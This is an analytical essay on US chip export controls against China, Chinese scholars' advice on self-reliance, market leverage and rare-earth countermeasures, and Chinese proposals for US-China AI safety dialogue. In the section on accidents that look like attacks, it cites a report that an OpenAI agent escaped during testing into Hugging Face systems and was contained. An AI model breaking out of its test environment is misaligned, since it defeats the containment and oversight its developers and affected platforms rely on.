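The events of November 2026 fit this fairly well. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for years that the company should be free to sell to China. He left that month, in part because of a relationship with the head of a firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips there, according to Technopolis News. Huang had been the main opponent of the "long-awaited" rule on remote computing, which followed within days of his departure. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule a sign of the affair's influence on the administration's policies.

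However, a government can close a gap in its own rules without aiming at containment. The department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to evade existing restrictions. The gap was real, since every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on banned Nvidia chips, according to Technopolis News. The affiliates rule, whose suspension runs out on 10 January 2027, will be a clearer test of the claim that the administration is only waiting for an opportunity. That claim will become harder to believe if the administration keeps suspending the rule in exchange for Chinese commitments when it is in a position to enforce it.

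Yao and Li better explain why a government bent on holding China back would sell it any chips. They argue that cutting off supply completely could speed up the development of substitutes abroad, whereas limits on the number and performance of the chips could keep foreign competitors in "a long-term follower position". Capped sales would then be a more efficient way to compete than a ban. Unlimited sales, or sales of Nvidia's newest chips, would contradict this explanation, but the January policy capped both volume and performance and kept the newest chips off limits.

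The argument's weakness is its evidence about motive. Yao and Li quote no American official who gave this reason for the H200 policy, but they cite American critics who thought it would have the opposite effect. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that the sales could substantially expand China's stock of computing power and speed up its military modernisation. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security thought the sales could narrow the technological gap.

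Money is a simpler explanation. The government took a share of the revenue from the H20 and charged a tariff on the H200. The withdrawn draft of March 2026 also supports this explanation, because it would have required buyers of more than 200,000 of Nvidia's latest chips to make "matching investment" in American AI. That condition would have applied to friendly countries, so containing China cannot explain it. Yao and Li themselves write that the administration gave security and industrial returns equal weight.

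Even if they are right about the follower position, it applies only to chips and AI. Keeping China a step behind in that field is selective suppression, and selling advanced processors to ByteDance and Tencent makes little sense as a way to limit China's economic growth.

Selling China good chips while withholding the best ones is close to the "sliding scale" approach that Sullivan abandoned in September 2022. An analyst who calls the H200 policy containment should therefore say the same of American policy before Sullivan's speech. On that view, the October 2022 rule made an existing containment policy harsher and was less of a watershed than Zhao Minghao thought.

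## What the analysts advised China to do about chips

Nearly every Chinese analyst who gave advice about the chip rules recommended self-reliance, which by then had been government policy for years. They disagreed about what it required. Some wanted Chinese companies to buy from one another even where they could still buy abroad, while others wanted them to keep trading with foreigners and learning from them. They also disagreed about whether to punish foreign companies that obeyed Washington and how much harm the rules were doing.

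### A supply chain inside China

Peking University professor Lu Feng drew up the most detailed industrial plan in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, published in the magazine Economic Herald in December 2022.

The plan starts from the fact that China has companies at almost every stage of chip production, but for years they did little business with one another. Chinese design firms thought the chipmaker SMIC too backward, so most of its orders came from abroad. HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, ordered its chips from TSMC in Taiwan. When the Shanghai toolmaker AMEC built China's first machines for etching circuits, mainland chipmakers would not buy them, so AMEC had to establish the product by selling to Taiwanese companies. Each Chinese firm therefore depended on foreign partners, which Washington could order to stop doing business with it.

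Lu blames a habit of following others. The state funded research projects that aimed at technical standards foreigners had already reached, and universities and institutes did most of the work. These projects did not create companies that supplied and bought from one another. He contrasts chips with electric cars, where China leads the world in production and sales. State programmes for electric cars could build on carmakers that already developed their own products. Lu thinks the chip industry received at least as much support but remained as loose as "scattered sand".

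Lu proposes two steps. Chipmakers would first replace the American equipment and materials on their production lines with Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and European ones. Later they would replace the remaining foreign items with Chinese ones. Lu does not insist on 100 per cent domestic content, as long as no foreign government can shut the line down.

Lu recommends starting at 28 nanometres, well behind the frontier. He argues that a plant running on Chinese machines gives Chinese toolmakers a customer and a chance to improve, after which the same companies can attempt 14 nanometres. He also cites demand, with figures showing that chips of 28 nanometres or larger made up nearly 61 per cent of world capacity in 2021, and those below 10 nanometres only 2 per cent.

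The second reason is weaker than it looks, because capacity is a poor measure of value. Lu himself reports that advanced chips brought in half of TSMC's revenue that year. 28-nanometre chips also cannot replace the processors that train AI models, the main target of the October 2022 rule. The plan would protect China's car and appliance makers from a future embargo long before it helped its AI developers. It might also be slow, since Wu Zihao, the former TSMC employee whose article disappeared from WeChat, thought China would need until 2030 to reach even Lu's starting point.

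Lu does not expect the market to bring these companies together by itself, because a chipmaker that fills a production line with unproven tools risks losses it cannot bear. He wants the Party leadership to set up a "Central Special Committee" like the one that oversaw China's atomic bomb, missile and nuclear submarine programmes. The new committee would answer directly to the leadership. Production lines would have to use Chinese tools, toolmakers would have to meet the lines' requirements, and designers would have to support manufacturing and testing. Companies would receive subsidies only for doing these things.

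The companies would still do the work, and Lu would judge them by whether their products could compete on price and performance. That test conflicts with requiring chipmakers to buy Chinese tools, because a toolmaker's sales would then no longer show whether its tools are any good. Lu recognises part of this difficulty when he says the task is more complex than the weapons programmes because it involves market competition.

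### Keeping the door open

Other analysts give foreign technology a larger role. Zhao Minghao of Fudan recommends combining self-reliance with openness. In Zhao's view, China should prepare for the worst and build its own chip industry, but it should also use its large market and many engineers to stay inside the global network of chip research. Qin and Jiang, also of Fudan, give self-reliance and openness equal weight.

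Lu writes that independent innovation does not mean shutting the door, and he doesn't expect Chinese companies to be the best at everything. But his advice differs from Zhao's when a Chinese chipmaker can still legally buy a better machine from abroad. Zhao's advice gives the company good reason to buy it, so that it can stay competitive and learn from using the machine. By Lu's reasoning, every such purchase takes a customer away from a Chinese toolmaker that cannot improve without one. Zhao offers no rule for choosing between the two aims when they conflict.

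Washington can make this choice harder by adjusting which chips it sells. Cui Fan, a trade specialist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, describes one such proposal in an October 2025 essay, translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. In August 2025, the American congressman John Moolenaar suggested a "rolling technical threshold", under which the United States would sell China chips only slightly better than the best China could make, and would keep China's total computing power below a tenth of its own. Each time Chinese designers improved their chips, they would face better American chips in their home market.

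Cui thinks Beijing's priorities changed between July and August. Until the summer, the government seemed to hope that Washington would relax its controls. It then began to put more weight on the security of American chips and on protecting Chinese chip companies from American competition. Cui presents this only as a personal observation, but it is better evidence than an outsider's guess because Cui sits on an expert group that advises the commerce ministry.

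Han and Xiong found a similar pattern in American policy advice. They work in Chengdu at a documentation and intelligence centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is separate from CASS. In an article submitted in May 2024 and published in 2026, they analysed three CSIS reports by a team with experience in the US Commerce Department. One recommendation was to loosen controls on lidar, a laser sensor used in self-driving cars, because Chinese companies had become strong in that market. If Washington follows such advice, self-reliance may be China's surest way to get a control lifted, but that would happen when China least needs the restricted technology.

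Their own advice is largely about preparation. They want the government to do the following:

- track American controls, work through their likely effects in advance and draw up countermeasures;
- inspect China's supply chains regularly for products that only foreigners can provide;
- stockpile what China cannot soon make, and look for other suppliers;
- set up a system through which companies and researchers report suspicious activity in sensitive fields such as chips and AI.

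Stockpiling makes openness useful to self-reliance, because companies buy abroad while they still can, which gives them time to develop replacements. It suits spare parts and materials better than AI processors, which newer models quickly overtake. Han and Xiong also want more international research, especially with developing countries, and want China to participate more in setting technical standards. The reporting system they recommend fits less well with these goals, because foreign scientists may hesitate to join a Chinese laboratory whose staff have been told to watch for suspicious behaviour.

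They are more selective than Lu about where to invest. They write that China already has an advantage in quantum communication, 5G and the packaging and testing of chips, but lags well behind in chip design and the most advanced manufacturing. They recommend that China catch up in the fields where it is behind and extend its existing leads, which would give it something to offer in exchange for what it lacks.

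Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University see open-source AI as a way around the hardware limits, which they call "changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车). Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and programmers around the world help improve them. An embargo on processors cannot stop the models from spreading over the internet. Lu and Cai think this is the most workable response to American pressure, and expect open-source models to become the technical foundation for an open, worldwide AI ecosystem built by China.

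The weakness of the open-source strategy is that it avoids the embargo only in distributing models. A company still needs many chips to train a model, and its users need chips to run it. Lu and Cai offer a partial answer, which is to use Chinese data centres in partner countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The US rule of November 2026 on remote computing has since made that much harder. Lu and Cai also describe an alliance of nearly ten Chinese chip and model companies, formed in 2025 to agree on common standards for hardware and software. The alliance resembles what Lu Feng wanted for chipmakers and toolmakers, so even the open-source strategy relies on a largely closed Chinese supply chain.

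In the Guancha.cn interview of August 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan also recommends limiting what developers give away through "tiered openness", in which the degree of openness depends on the technology. Cai calls for better licences, patents and records of where a technology came from. Releasing a model openly attracts users abroad, but it also lets competitors use the work.

### The Chinese market as a weapon

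Several analysts thought China could make the controls expensive for the companies that complied with them. Lu Feng argues that the United States' "nuclear weapon" is its technology and China's is its market. Buyers in China accounted for $192.5 billion of the world's $555.9 billion in chip sales in 2021, or 34.6 per cent. Lu proposes that any foreign company that carries out American sanctions undergo government scrutiny before it can sell in China. If the Dutch company ASML stopped exporting its most advanced lithography machines, Lu would have China block sales of its ordinary ones, which earn ASML more. That would also give Chinese lithography companies room to grow.

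He also suggests that once Chinese companies dominate the market for older chips, China could answer an embargo on the most advanced 20 per cent of chips by withholding the other 80 per cent. Carmakers would suffer immediately, because most chips in a car are older types.

Shen Yi and Mo Fei of Fudan would use the market more sparingly. In the passages that ChinaTalk published, they advise Beijing to keep opening up to the world so that access to China, and the profits American companies earn there, can serve as leverage and "when necessary, a strategic weapon". They reason that a threat to shut companies out works only while those companies have something to lose.

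Lu's plan conflicts with itself. Lu wants China to use its market power until it becomes self-reliant, but that power would gradually shrink as China bought more chips and tools from its own companies and had fewer foreign purchases left to cancel.

Lu also exaggerates China's power as a buyer. He writes that companies such as Qualcomm and Nvidia earn more than 70 per cent of their revenue in China, but Zhao cites Nvidia's finance chief, who in 2023 put China's share of sales in the relevant business at 20 to 25 per cent. Zhao also reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American companies would lose 18 per cent of the world market and 37 per cent of their revenue if the United States banned all chip sales to China. The loss would be similar if China refused to buy. The prospect of such losses was enough to make chief executives lobby in Washington, but no American chip company's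 survival clearly depends on China.

A more immediate problem with the ASML proposal is that blocking the company's ordinary machines would hurt Chinese chipmakers before Chinese suppliers could offer replacements. The first step of Lu's industrial plan replaces American tools partly with European ones, and ASML is Europe's leading maker of lithography machines. ASML had less at stake than the Chinese chipmakers, since Zhao puts its 2021 revenue from customers in China at about 15 per cent. It also had little say over what it could sell, because it must obey Dutch export law.

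### Working on America's allies

Lu proposed punishing an allied company, but most of the other analysts preferred to win over its government because they believed America's allies had interests of their own. Shen and Mo argue that the appeal of the Chinese market and unease about American technological dominance limit allied cooperation with Washington. They point out that South Korea could not simply break with China because China was its largest chip customer. They also report that Japan had refused, despite American pressure, to stop Nikon from selling lithography equipment to China.

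Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls soon afterwards, in 2023. Shen and Mo were right that the allies would not copy every American measure, but they underestimated how far allied governments would go against the wishes of their own exporters.

Chang and Li of CASS's comparison of "de-risking" policies helps explain the result. The policies could hurt American, European and Japanese companies, yet all three governments wanted to protect their most advanced technology. Chinese diplomats would therefore have more room to negotiate on ordinary trade and older chips than on the machines China most wanted.

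Zhao nevertheless advises China to try to break up the American "chip alliance" by guiding its members towards a better balance between development and security. *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, by two economists, recommends a broader and less confrontational approach. It calls for China to improve relations with American allies, trade more with developing countries, keep investing in its own science and stay open to talks with Washington.

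Cai Cuihong's more recent advice, in the Guancha.cn interview, is even more modest. Cai argues that China should help countries such as France and Japan reduce their dependence on any single supplier, including China, rather than try to pull them onto its side. With industrial countries, this would mean joint research, common standards and access to each other's markets. Countries that mainly want to use AI could get Chinese models adapted to local needs. Foreign governments would find this much easier than leaving an alliance, so it has a better chance of success, but it would not by itself get China any lithography machines.

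Ding (2024), in *Implications of guardrail clauses in U.S. CHIPS and Science Act*, recommends a legal response to the conditions that the US government attached to its chip subsidies. These conditions limit who may apply, how far recipients may expand in China and what research they may do with Chinese partners. Ding advises China to improve its own legislation, use international rules and help write new ones.

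### Answering controls with controls

By 2025 China was using export controls of its own, most effectively on rare earths, a group of metals that makers of magnets and many electronic products need. On 9 October the commerce ministry extended these controls beyond China's borders. American officials called the move an escalation that came "out of the blue". Cui Fan defends it as an answer to the US affiliates rule, and reconstructs the months before it to show that the United States kept acting first:

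1. On 12 May, negotiators in Geneva announced a truce on tariffs. A day later the US Commerce Department published its guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips.
2. In late May, Washington restricted exports of ethane, told three suppliers of chip design software to stop serving Chinese customers, and paused licences for sales to COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft maker. Foreign media reported that it was trying to speed up Chinese exports of rare earths.
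3. In London on 9 and 10 June, China agreed to approve qualifying export applications, and the United States agreed to remove some restrictions. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had given any ground on export controls in talks with China.
4. On 12 September, just before another round of talks in Madrid, the United States added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List. China responded the next day with trade investigations into American analogue chips and into discrimination against its chip industry. Washington listed 11 more Chinese entities straight after the talks.
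5. On 29 September the affiliates rule extended restrictions from some 1,100 Chinese entities to many thousands, by Cui's account. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, the following day. Cui says it acted under American pressure and cited the new rule.
6. On 9 October China issued its rare-earth rules.

Under the Chinese rules, a foreign manufacturer could need a licence from Beijing to sell a product abroad if certain Chinese rare-earth materials made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its value. The same applied if the manufacturer had used Chinese rare-earth technology. China also adopted a 50 per cent ownership rule like the American one.

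Cui argues that all of this has American precedents. The United States has long claimed authority over foreign goods that contain American parts or rely on American technology. Cui writes that in October 2022 it cut the minimum American content needed to claim that authority to zero for some goods bound for China. China's system is also smaller, covering about 900 items against more than 3,000 in the United States. Its list of controlled foreign organisations had 82 names, 74 of them American, and by October 2025 China had lifted or suspended its measures against 28 of those. Cui adds that the rare-earth rules did not single out any country, so civilian buyers in the United States could still apply for licences.

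These comparisons leave out how much the world depends on each item. A critic at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, replied that an equivalent American step would require a licence for every sale, anywhere, of a chip made with American technology. Cui answers that critics would hardly have been happier if China had copied the American practice of sorting countries into friends and adversaries. That is a fair point about double standards, but it does not address how many countries the rules affect. The rules were aimed at Washington, but their worldwide reach made it harder for China to win over other countries. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, cited that reach to argue that China was taking on the world, and called on allies to unite against it.

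China's system is also less even-handed than Cui suggests. Cui's own essay mentions a December 2024 order under which China would in principle refuse to license exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

An American official objected that nobody could have written such complicated rules in two weeks, and Cui agrees. The Party called in 2019 for laws that would apply outside China, and an export control law followed in 2020. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 gave the ministry the power it used ten months later. China had been building the means to act for years, though the affiliates rule may explain when it acted.

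Cui says the aim was to deter further harm and bring both sides back to cooperation, and proposes three commitments for future talks. Neither side would introduce new restrictions while they negotiated ("standstill"). They would gradually reduce existing ones ("rollback"), and neither would later undo what they had agreed ("ratchet"). A standstill would have ruled out both the affiliates rule and the Chinese reply to it.

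Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua defended China's controls on broader grounds at a conference in The Hague that month. According to CISS's *Sun Chenghao Attends International Symposium in the Netherlands* (2025), he too described them as a response to a changing international environment, but he also called export control a key instrument of technology governance and "strategic statecraft". On Cui's account, China could trade its controls for American concessions, while Sun's gives it more reason to keep them whatever Washington does. The difference matters to European manufacturers deciding whether to look for rare earths elsewhere.

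China's rare earth controls seem to have worked as a bargaining tactic. Within weeks, Washington suspended the affiliates rule in return for Chinese commitments, which years of complaints about American controls had not achieved. The underlying restrictions on chips and tools stayed in place. The rare earth controls may also eventually hurt China, because foreign buyers who fear losing its supply have a reason to develop other sources. Many Chinese analysts expected American chip controls to push China to develop alternatives in the same way.

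### Whether pressure makes China stronger

Chinese writers call this the forcing effect (倒逼), meaning that outside pressure pushes companies to develop what they would otherwise have bought. As a chain of causes, it runs as follows:

1. The United States stops its companies from selling a product to China.
2. Chinese customers who preferred the American product have to buy a Chinese one.
3. The Chinese supplier earns more and learns from its customers where the product fails.
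4. It spends the money on research, and the product improves.
5. Customers keep buying the Chinese product even if the American one returns.
6. Production on a large scale brings the price down, and the supplier starts to win customers abroad.

Shen and Mo make the optimistic case most confidently. They argue that Chinese companies already made many of the products in question but could not compete with better-established American companies, and that the export bans drove those competitors out of the Chinese market. They call the resulting discomfort the best possible stimulus and expect China's productive power to eventually rewrite the rules. Sun Haiyong of SIIS, a week after the October 2022 rule, also thought that American pressure would strengthen the drive for independent innovation over the medium to long term.

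Some evidence supports the early links. Lu Feng reports that Chinese chipmakers began to order Chinese equipment and materials only after American sanctions hit them. But he also says those products were not yet good enough to replace more than a small part of China's imports, so the later links were still only hoped for.

This process can fail at several points. Customers may switch to another foreign supplier instead of a Chinese one. Washington can allow sales again just as a Chinese product becomes competitive, which is how Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue interpret the return of Nvidia's H20. A Chinese supplier whose customers have no alternative may not bother to improve. Even steady improvement will not close the gap if American companies improve faster.

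It is also hard to tell how much the controls contributed to the growth of Chinese toolmakers, which would probably have grown anyway because Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before 2022. Zhao's warning that the controls may backfire on the United States relies largely on Western business leaders and researchers. They include John Neuffer, head of the US semiconductor industry's trade association, whose members wanted to keep selling to China.

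Even the optimists expected the controls to hurt China at first. Shen and Mo wrote that the restrictions would create "real obstacles" for Chinese industry and give the United States time to pull ahead, though they doubted it would use that time well. Han and Xiong predicted disrupted supplies and slower progress in frontier technologies, and said only that the pressure "may" speed up Chinese independence in the long run.

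Cai Cuihong gave the clearest warning, saying in the Guancha.cn interview that the controls could force China to improve its own technology, "but it is not automatic". Cai thought they would probably raise costs in the short term, encourage substitutes in the medium term and perhaps lead to a different technological system in the long term. A leap in capability would come only after a long process, and only if China advanced in frontier technology, basic research, industrial use and its global reach at the same time. If Chinese companies merely duplicated one another's work or produced low-grade substitutes, the pressure could "entrench the technology gap".

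Cai does not explain how that would happen, but if ten companies each develop a similar chip, they divide the available engineers and customers among them, and none may grow large enough to reach the frontier. AI developers who have to use these chips take longer and spend more to train each model. Meanwhile, their American competitors train on better chips and use the income from better models to buy more of those chips.

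The weaknesses Cai lists make this a serious possibility. China is short of advanced manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and the software that makes chips usable. It lacks experienced chip architects and does not always put its computing power where the demand is. Private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times China's in 2025, although Cai notes that the figure excludes Chinese state funds.

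The warning deserves more weight than the earlier optimism, because it was riskier to publish and because Cai had seen nearly four years of controls, while Shen and Mo had seen only the first bans. Cai also said that the controls had failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier, so the warning doesn't mean Cai thought they were working.

These judgements lead to different advice. Shen and Mo advise China to stay calm and be patient, which makes sense if American bans will have much the same effect as industrial policy. If Cai is right, the government has to make sure that protected companies keep improving and do not all build the same thing. Lu Feng's committee could help by directing orders and subsidies to the companies that most need them. It could also produce the low-grade substitution that Cai fears, if companies with 28-nanometre production lines had secure customers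 at home and saw no reason to attempt 14 nanometres.

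## Who favoured working with the United States on AI risk

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Xi and Biden had agreed in San Francisco the previous November. Officials discussed the technology's risks, its global governance and each country's other concerns. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round of talks followed Trump's return to office. The two governments agreed to restart them only when he visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University's AI governance centre, CGAIG.

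The clearest support for working with the United States on AI risk came from universities:

- **Tsinghua:** Sun Chenghao (from February 2024), Xue Lan (April 2026), Xiao Qian (May and September 2026) and Dong Ting (June 2026).
- **Tongji:** Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (October 2025).
- **Peking University:** Qi Haotian (June 2026).
- **Fudan:** three research assistants at the AI governance centre (May 2026) and Cai Cuihong (August 2026).

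Some supporters of cooperation also criticised the chip rules. Lu and Cai Yue called American policy a "comprehensive blockade" of Chinese AI in the same article where they proposed an AI hotline.

The positions of CICIR and CASS are harder to determine. In April 2023 Li Zheng of CICIR warned that nobody was immune from AI's social harms and security threats. In January 2024 Li wrote for China-US Focus that nobody could risk ignoring AI's benefits or falling behind in international competition. These views could support both competition and talks, so they don't show whether Li, let alone CICIR, favoured talks with Washington. Tao Wenzhao of CASS welcomed the science agreement of December 2024, but supporting joint research does not necessarily mean supporting talks on AI risk.

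On 20 September 2026, Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described that month's exchange as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the dialogue would cover AI's "risks and benefits". The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

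All the analysts' proposals came before the September agreement, and some came before the May one.

### Unofficial talks

Much of Tsinghua's work grew out of a Track II dialogue, in which scholars and former officials of two countries meet without authority to commit their governments. Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held this dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. CISS counts 14 rounds in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("The development, use and governance of AI in China and the United States"), a collection of five essays it published in June 2026. Each side has also published three studies of AI terms, because negotiators who use a word differently can mistakenly think they agree.

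Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes that Track II talks have covered loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, biological risks and how to build trust. In Xiao's experience, many Chinese and American experts share very similar fears about where AI is heading, whatever their politics. This evidence is first-hand, but people who join such talks are probably more worried about AI and more willing to cooperate than colleagues who do not.

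CISS organises the dialogue, so when it recommends more dialogue it is partly recommending more of its own work. It also does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries, so its proposals can reach officials. Qi, an associate professor at Peking University, writes in the CISS collection that Track II talks have had a real effect on policy, but gives no example.

Lu and Cai value unofficial contact because they believe it survives bad political relations. They note that Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft's research arm kept working together during Trump's first term. By September 2026, however, Xiao was reporting that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet. Xiao suggested meeting online or in third countries, and asked that taking part in good faith not make it harder for anyone to travel afterwards.

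### Xiao's agenda for the government talks

The fullest agenda for the official dialogue is Xiao's, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). It borrows three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts:

- **Misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups.** The governments would agree on kinds of critical infrastructure to protect, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities they consider unacceptable. They would also work together against fraud and deepfakes, and make sure that each country's systems could read the other's labels for AI-generated content.
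- **Malfunction of advanced systems.** A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare methods of testing models before release, classifying risks and reporting incidents.
- **Systemic risks.** The governments would discuss how to protect children and how AI affects jobs and education.

Xiao expects the earliest progress on misuse, because neither government wants terrorists to have powerful AI. The negative lists may be harder to achieve than Xiao suggests. Criminals will not follow a voluntary list, so in practice it would restrain the two governments' own hackers. Each government would have to give up operations it might find useful and would struggle to verify that the other had done the same.

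Xiao thinks systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive subject, and so a good place to show goodwill. But these are also the risks for which cooperation is least necessary, since China can protect children from harmful chatbots without American help but cannot by itself stop a criminal group abroad from misusing an American model.

In May, before the Beijing summit had produced an agreement, Xiao's proposals were more general. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) called for more expert talks, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and measures to build trust over military AI. By September the two governments had an official dialogue to plan for, and Xiao criticised both sides' preparations. Washington said it wanted to discuss shared risks while it widened its restrictions on Chinese AI. Beijing asked for substantive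 technical talks but had not publicly set out what it wanted from them, which left the United States to propose much of the agenda. Xiao also asked both sides to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

### Accidents that look like attacks

Several of the analysts feared that one government might mistake an AI accident for an attack by the other. An AI system might, for example, damage a foreign power grid without anyone having ordered it to. The foreign government would have little time to find the cause, and if it already distrusted the other, it might assume the damage was deliberate and retaliate. A channel between the two governments would give them a chance to compare facts first.

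Xiao recommends starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a formal crisis mechanism. One reason to start small is that most people who understand the most advanced AI work in companies and universities, while the governments with the authority to manage a crisis are still building their expertise.

Xiao cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Xiao sees this as a sign of how much international cooperation matters when AI fails unexpectedly. The incident may be better evidence for the value of open-source software, since anyone can download an open-source model without cooperation between Beijing and Washington.

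Qi would give a military AI channel a deliberately narrow job. Officials would use it to establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, how far it had spread and whether someone had disguised it. They would leave the question of blame for later. Qi suggests a short standard message covering:

- when the incident happened;
- which sectors it affected;
- how confident the sender was about its cause;
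- any signs of deception;
- what the sender had done to contain it.

The obvious weakness is that a government could launch an attack and report it as an accident. The details in Qi's message would reduce this risk slightly, because the receiving side could check the reported times and affected sectors against its own observations. Qi is cautious about the idea, warning that recognising a common danger may not be enough to overcome mutual suspicion.

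Dong, a researcher at CISS, applies the same reasoning to faked videos and images. Dong observes that Chinese and American experts have discussed military AI, biosecurity and cybersecurity but hardly ever disinformation, which governments usually raise only to accuse each other. Dong's model is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to decode. The two countries agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963 and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong thinks the hotline gave leaders a few hours before they had to react, though it settled none of their underlying disputes.

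Dong says analysing a faked video can take days or weeks, so a few hours would not be enough. In that time, one government might be able to ask the other whether it had made the video, but the answer would help only if the first government believed it.

Dong also wants each country to publish more authoritative material in a form that AI systems can read, so that chatbots have reliable sources on subjects such as Taiwan and trade disputes. This is less clearly a safety measure, because both governments are parties to those disputes and each would have an incentive to publish its own version of events.

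Lu and Cai recommended a hotline for AI emergencies in October 2025, eleven months before Bessent proposed his alert system. The official proposal came from the American side, so it is poor evidence that the Chinese analysts persuaded Beijing.

### Nuclear weapons and armed forces

In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai Cuihong says the most urgent task is to stop AI from causing military misjudgements, and especially to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Sun, Xiao's colleague at CISS, has the most detailed plan for building on Xi and Biden's 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

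In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun suggests first asking Britain, France and Russia to accept the same principle, and taking it to the United Nations. China and the United States could then consider applying it to other powerful strategic weapons, beginning with unofficial talks about which ones to include. They could also divide the use of nuclear weapons into steps, from deployment to the final decision, and look for where AI adds risk.

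Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and that some uses could be beneficial, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses to forbid. Qi explains that this is difficult because AI can be used at many stages before a launch, such as collecting intelligence, spotting a target or advising a commander. A human may make the final decision while relying on a faulty system for everything they know about the situation.

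The principle of human control is easy to announce, partly because neither country can check whether the other observes it. Sun's more detailed version would be more useful, but it would require the two militaries to discuss systems they keep secret. Sun accepts that this is unlikely to happen soon, because trust is lacking and verification is difficult.

Lu and Cai are more positive about the nuclear precedent. They write that China and the United States once built fairly stable trust and crisis management in this field, although they think AI will be harder because the same technology has civilian and military uses. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American who has negotiated with China, was more doubtful. Asked at a Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, he replied, "The short answer is no." According to China Daily's *Experts chart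 practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he argued that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought they could make more progress on standards and guidelines.

The American government also began with a different priority. In May 2026 Bessent described the planned talks mainly as a way to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Xiao's September agenda, which puts misuse by such groups first, is closer to this than Cai Cuihong's or Sun's. By November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

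### What each side would have to reveal

Cooperation on AI safety could help a rival if it meant handing over the technology itself. To avoid this, Cai Cuihong gives three criteria for choosing subjects: the risk crosses borders, no country can deal with it alone, and neither side has to open up its most sensitive technology. Cai therefore expects little cooperation soon on core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips or military applications.

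Cai rules out military applications but puts military misjudgement first. These positions are compatible, because governments don't have to explain how an AI system works to agree on what it must not decide.

Most of the analysts' proposals would pass Cai's third test:

| Proposal | Who supported it | What each side would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Cai Cuihong, Sun | Nothing to state the principle, but a great deal to prove compliance |
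| Emergency contacts | Xiao, Qi, Cai Cuihong, Lu and Cai | That something had gone wrong, and roughly how far it had spread |
| Shared methods of testing models | Xiao, Cai Cuihong, Lu and Cai | The tests, but not the models |
| Compatible labels for AI-generated content | Xiao, Cai Cuihong, Dong | The format of the labels |
| Limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks | Xiao, Cai Cuihong | Which kinds of target or attack are off limits |
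| Health, climate and disaster warning | Cai Cuihong, Sun | Some data and software, but not the most advanced models |
| Joint work on safety technology | Xue | Research methods and results |
| Joint research on generative AI | Lu and Cai | Possibly knowledge that would improve the other side's models |

The last proposal is the clearest exception. Lu and Cai suggest joint research on generative AI, systems that combine text with images or sound, and brain-inspired computing. They hope this would reduce misjudgement and act as an "academic bridge" when political relations are bad. But researchers who learn why a model behaves as it does may also find ways to make it more capable. Washington would be unlikely to approve the work while it restricts the chips that China needs to train such models.

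The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Lu and Cai's own abstract, which recommends a different approach for each of four fields. The two countries would keep competition under control in basic research, cooperate more closely on studying risks, look for ways to complement each other in civilian uses, and concentrate on crisis management in security. Much of the joint research Lu and Cai suggest would count as basic research, where they assume in the abstract that the countries will compete. The body of the article never discusses the four fields in turn, so it is unclear how Lu and Cai would separate research on risks from research on the technology that creates them.

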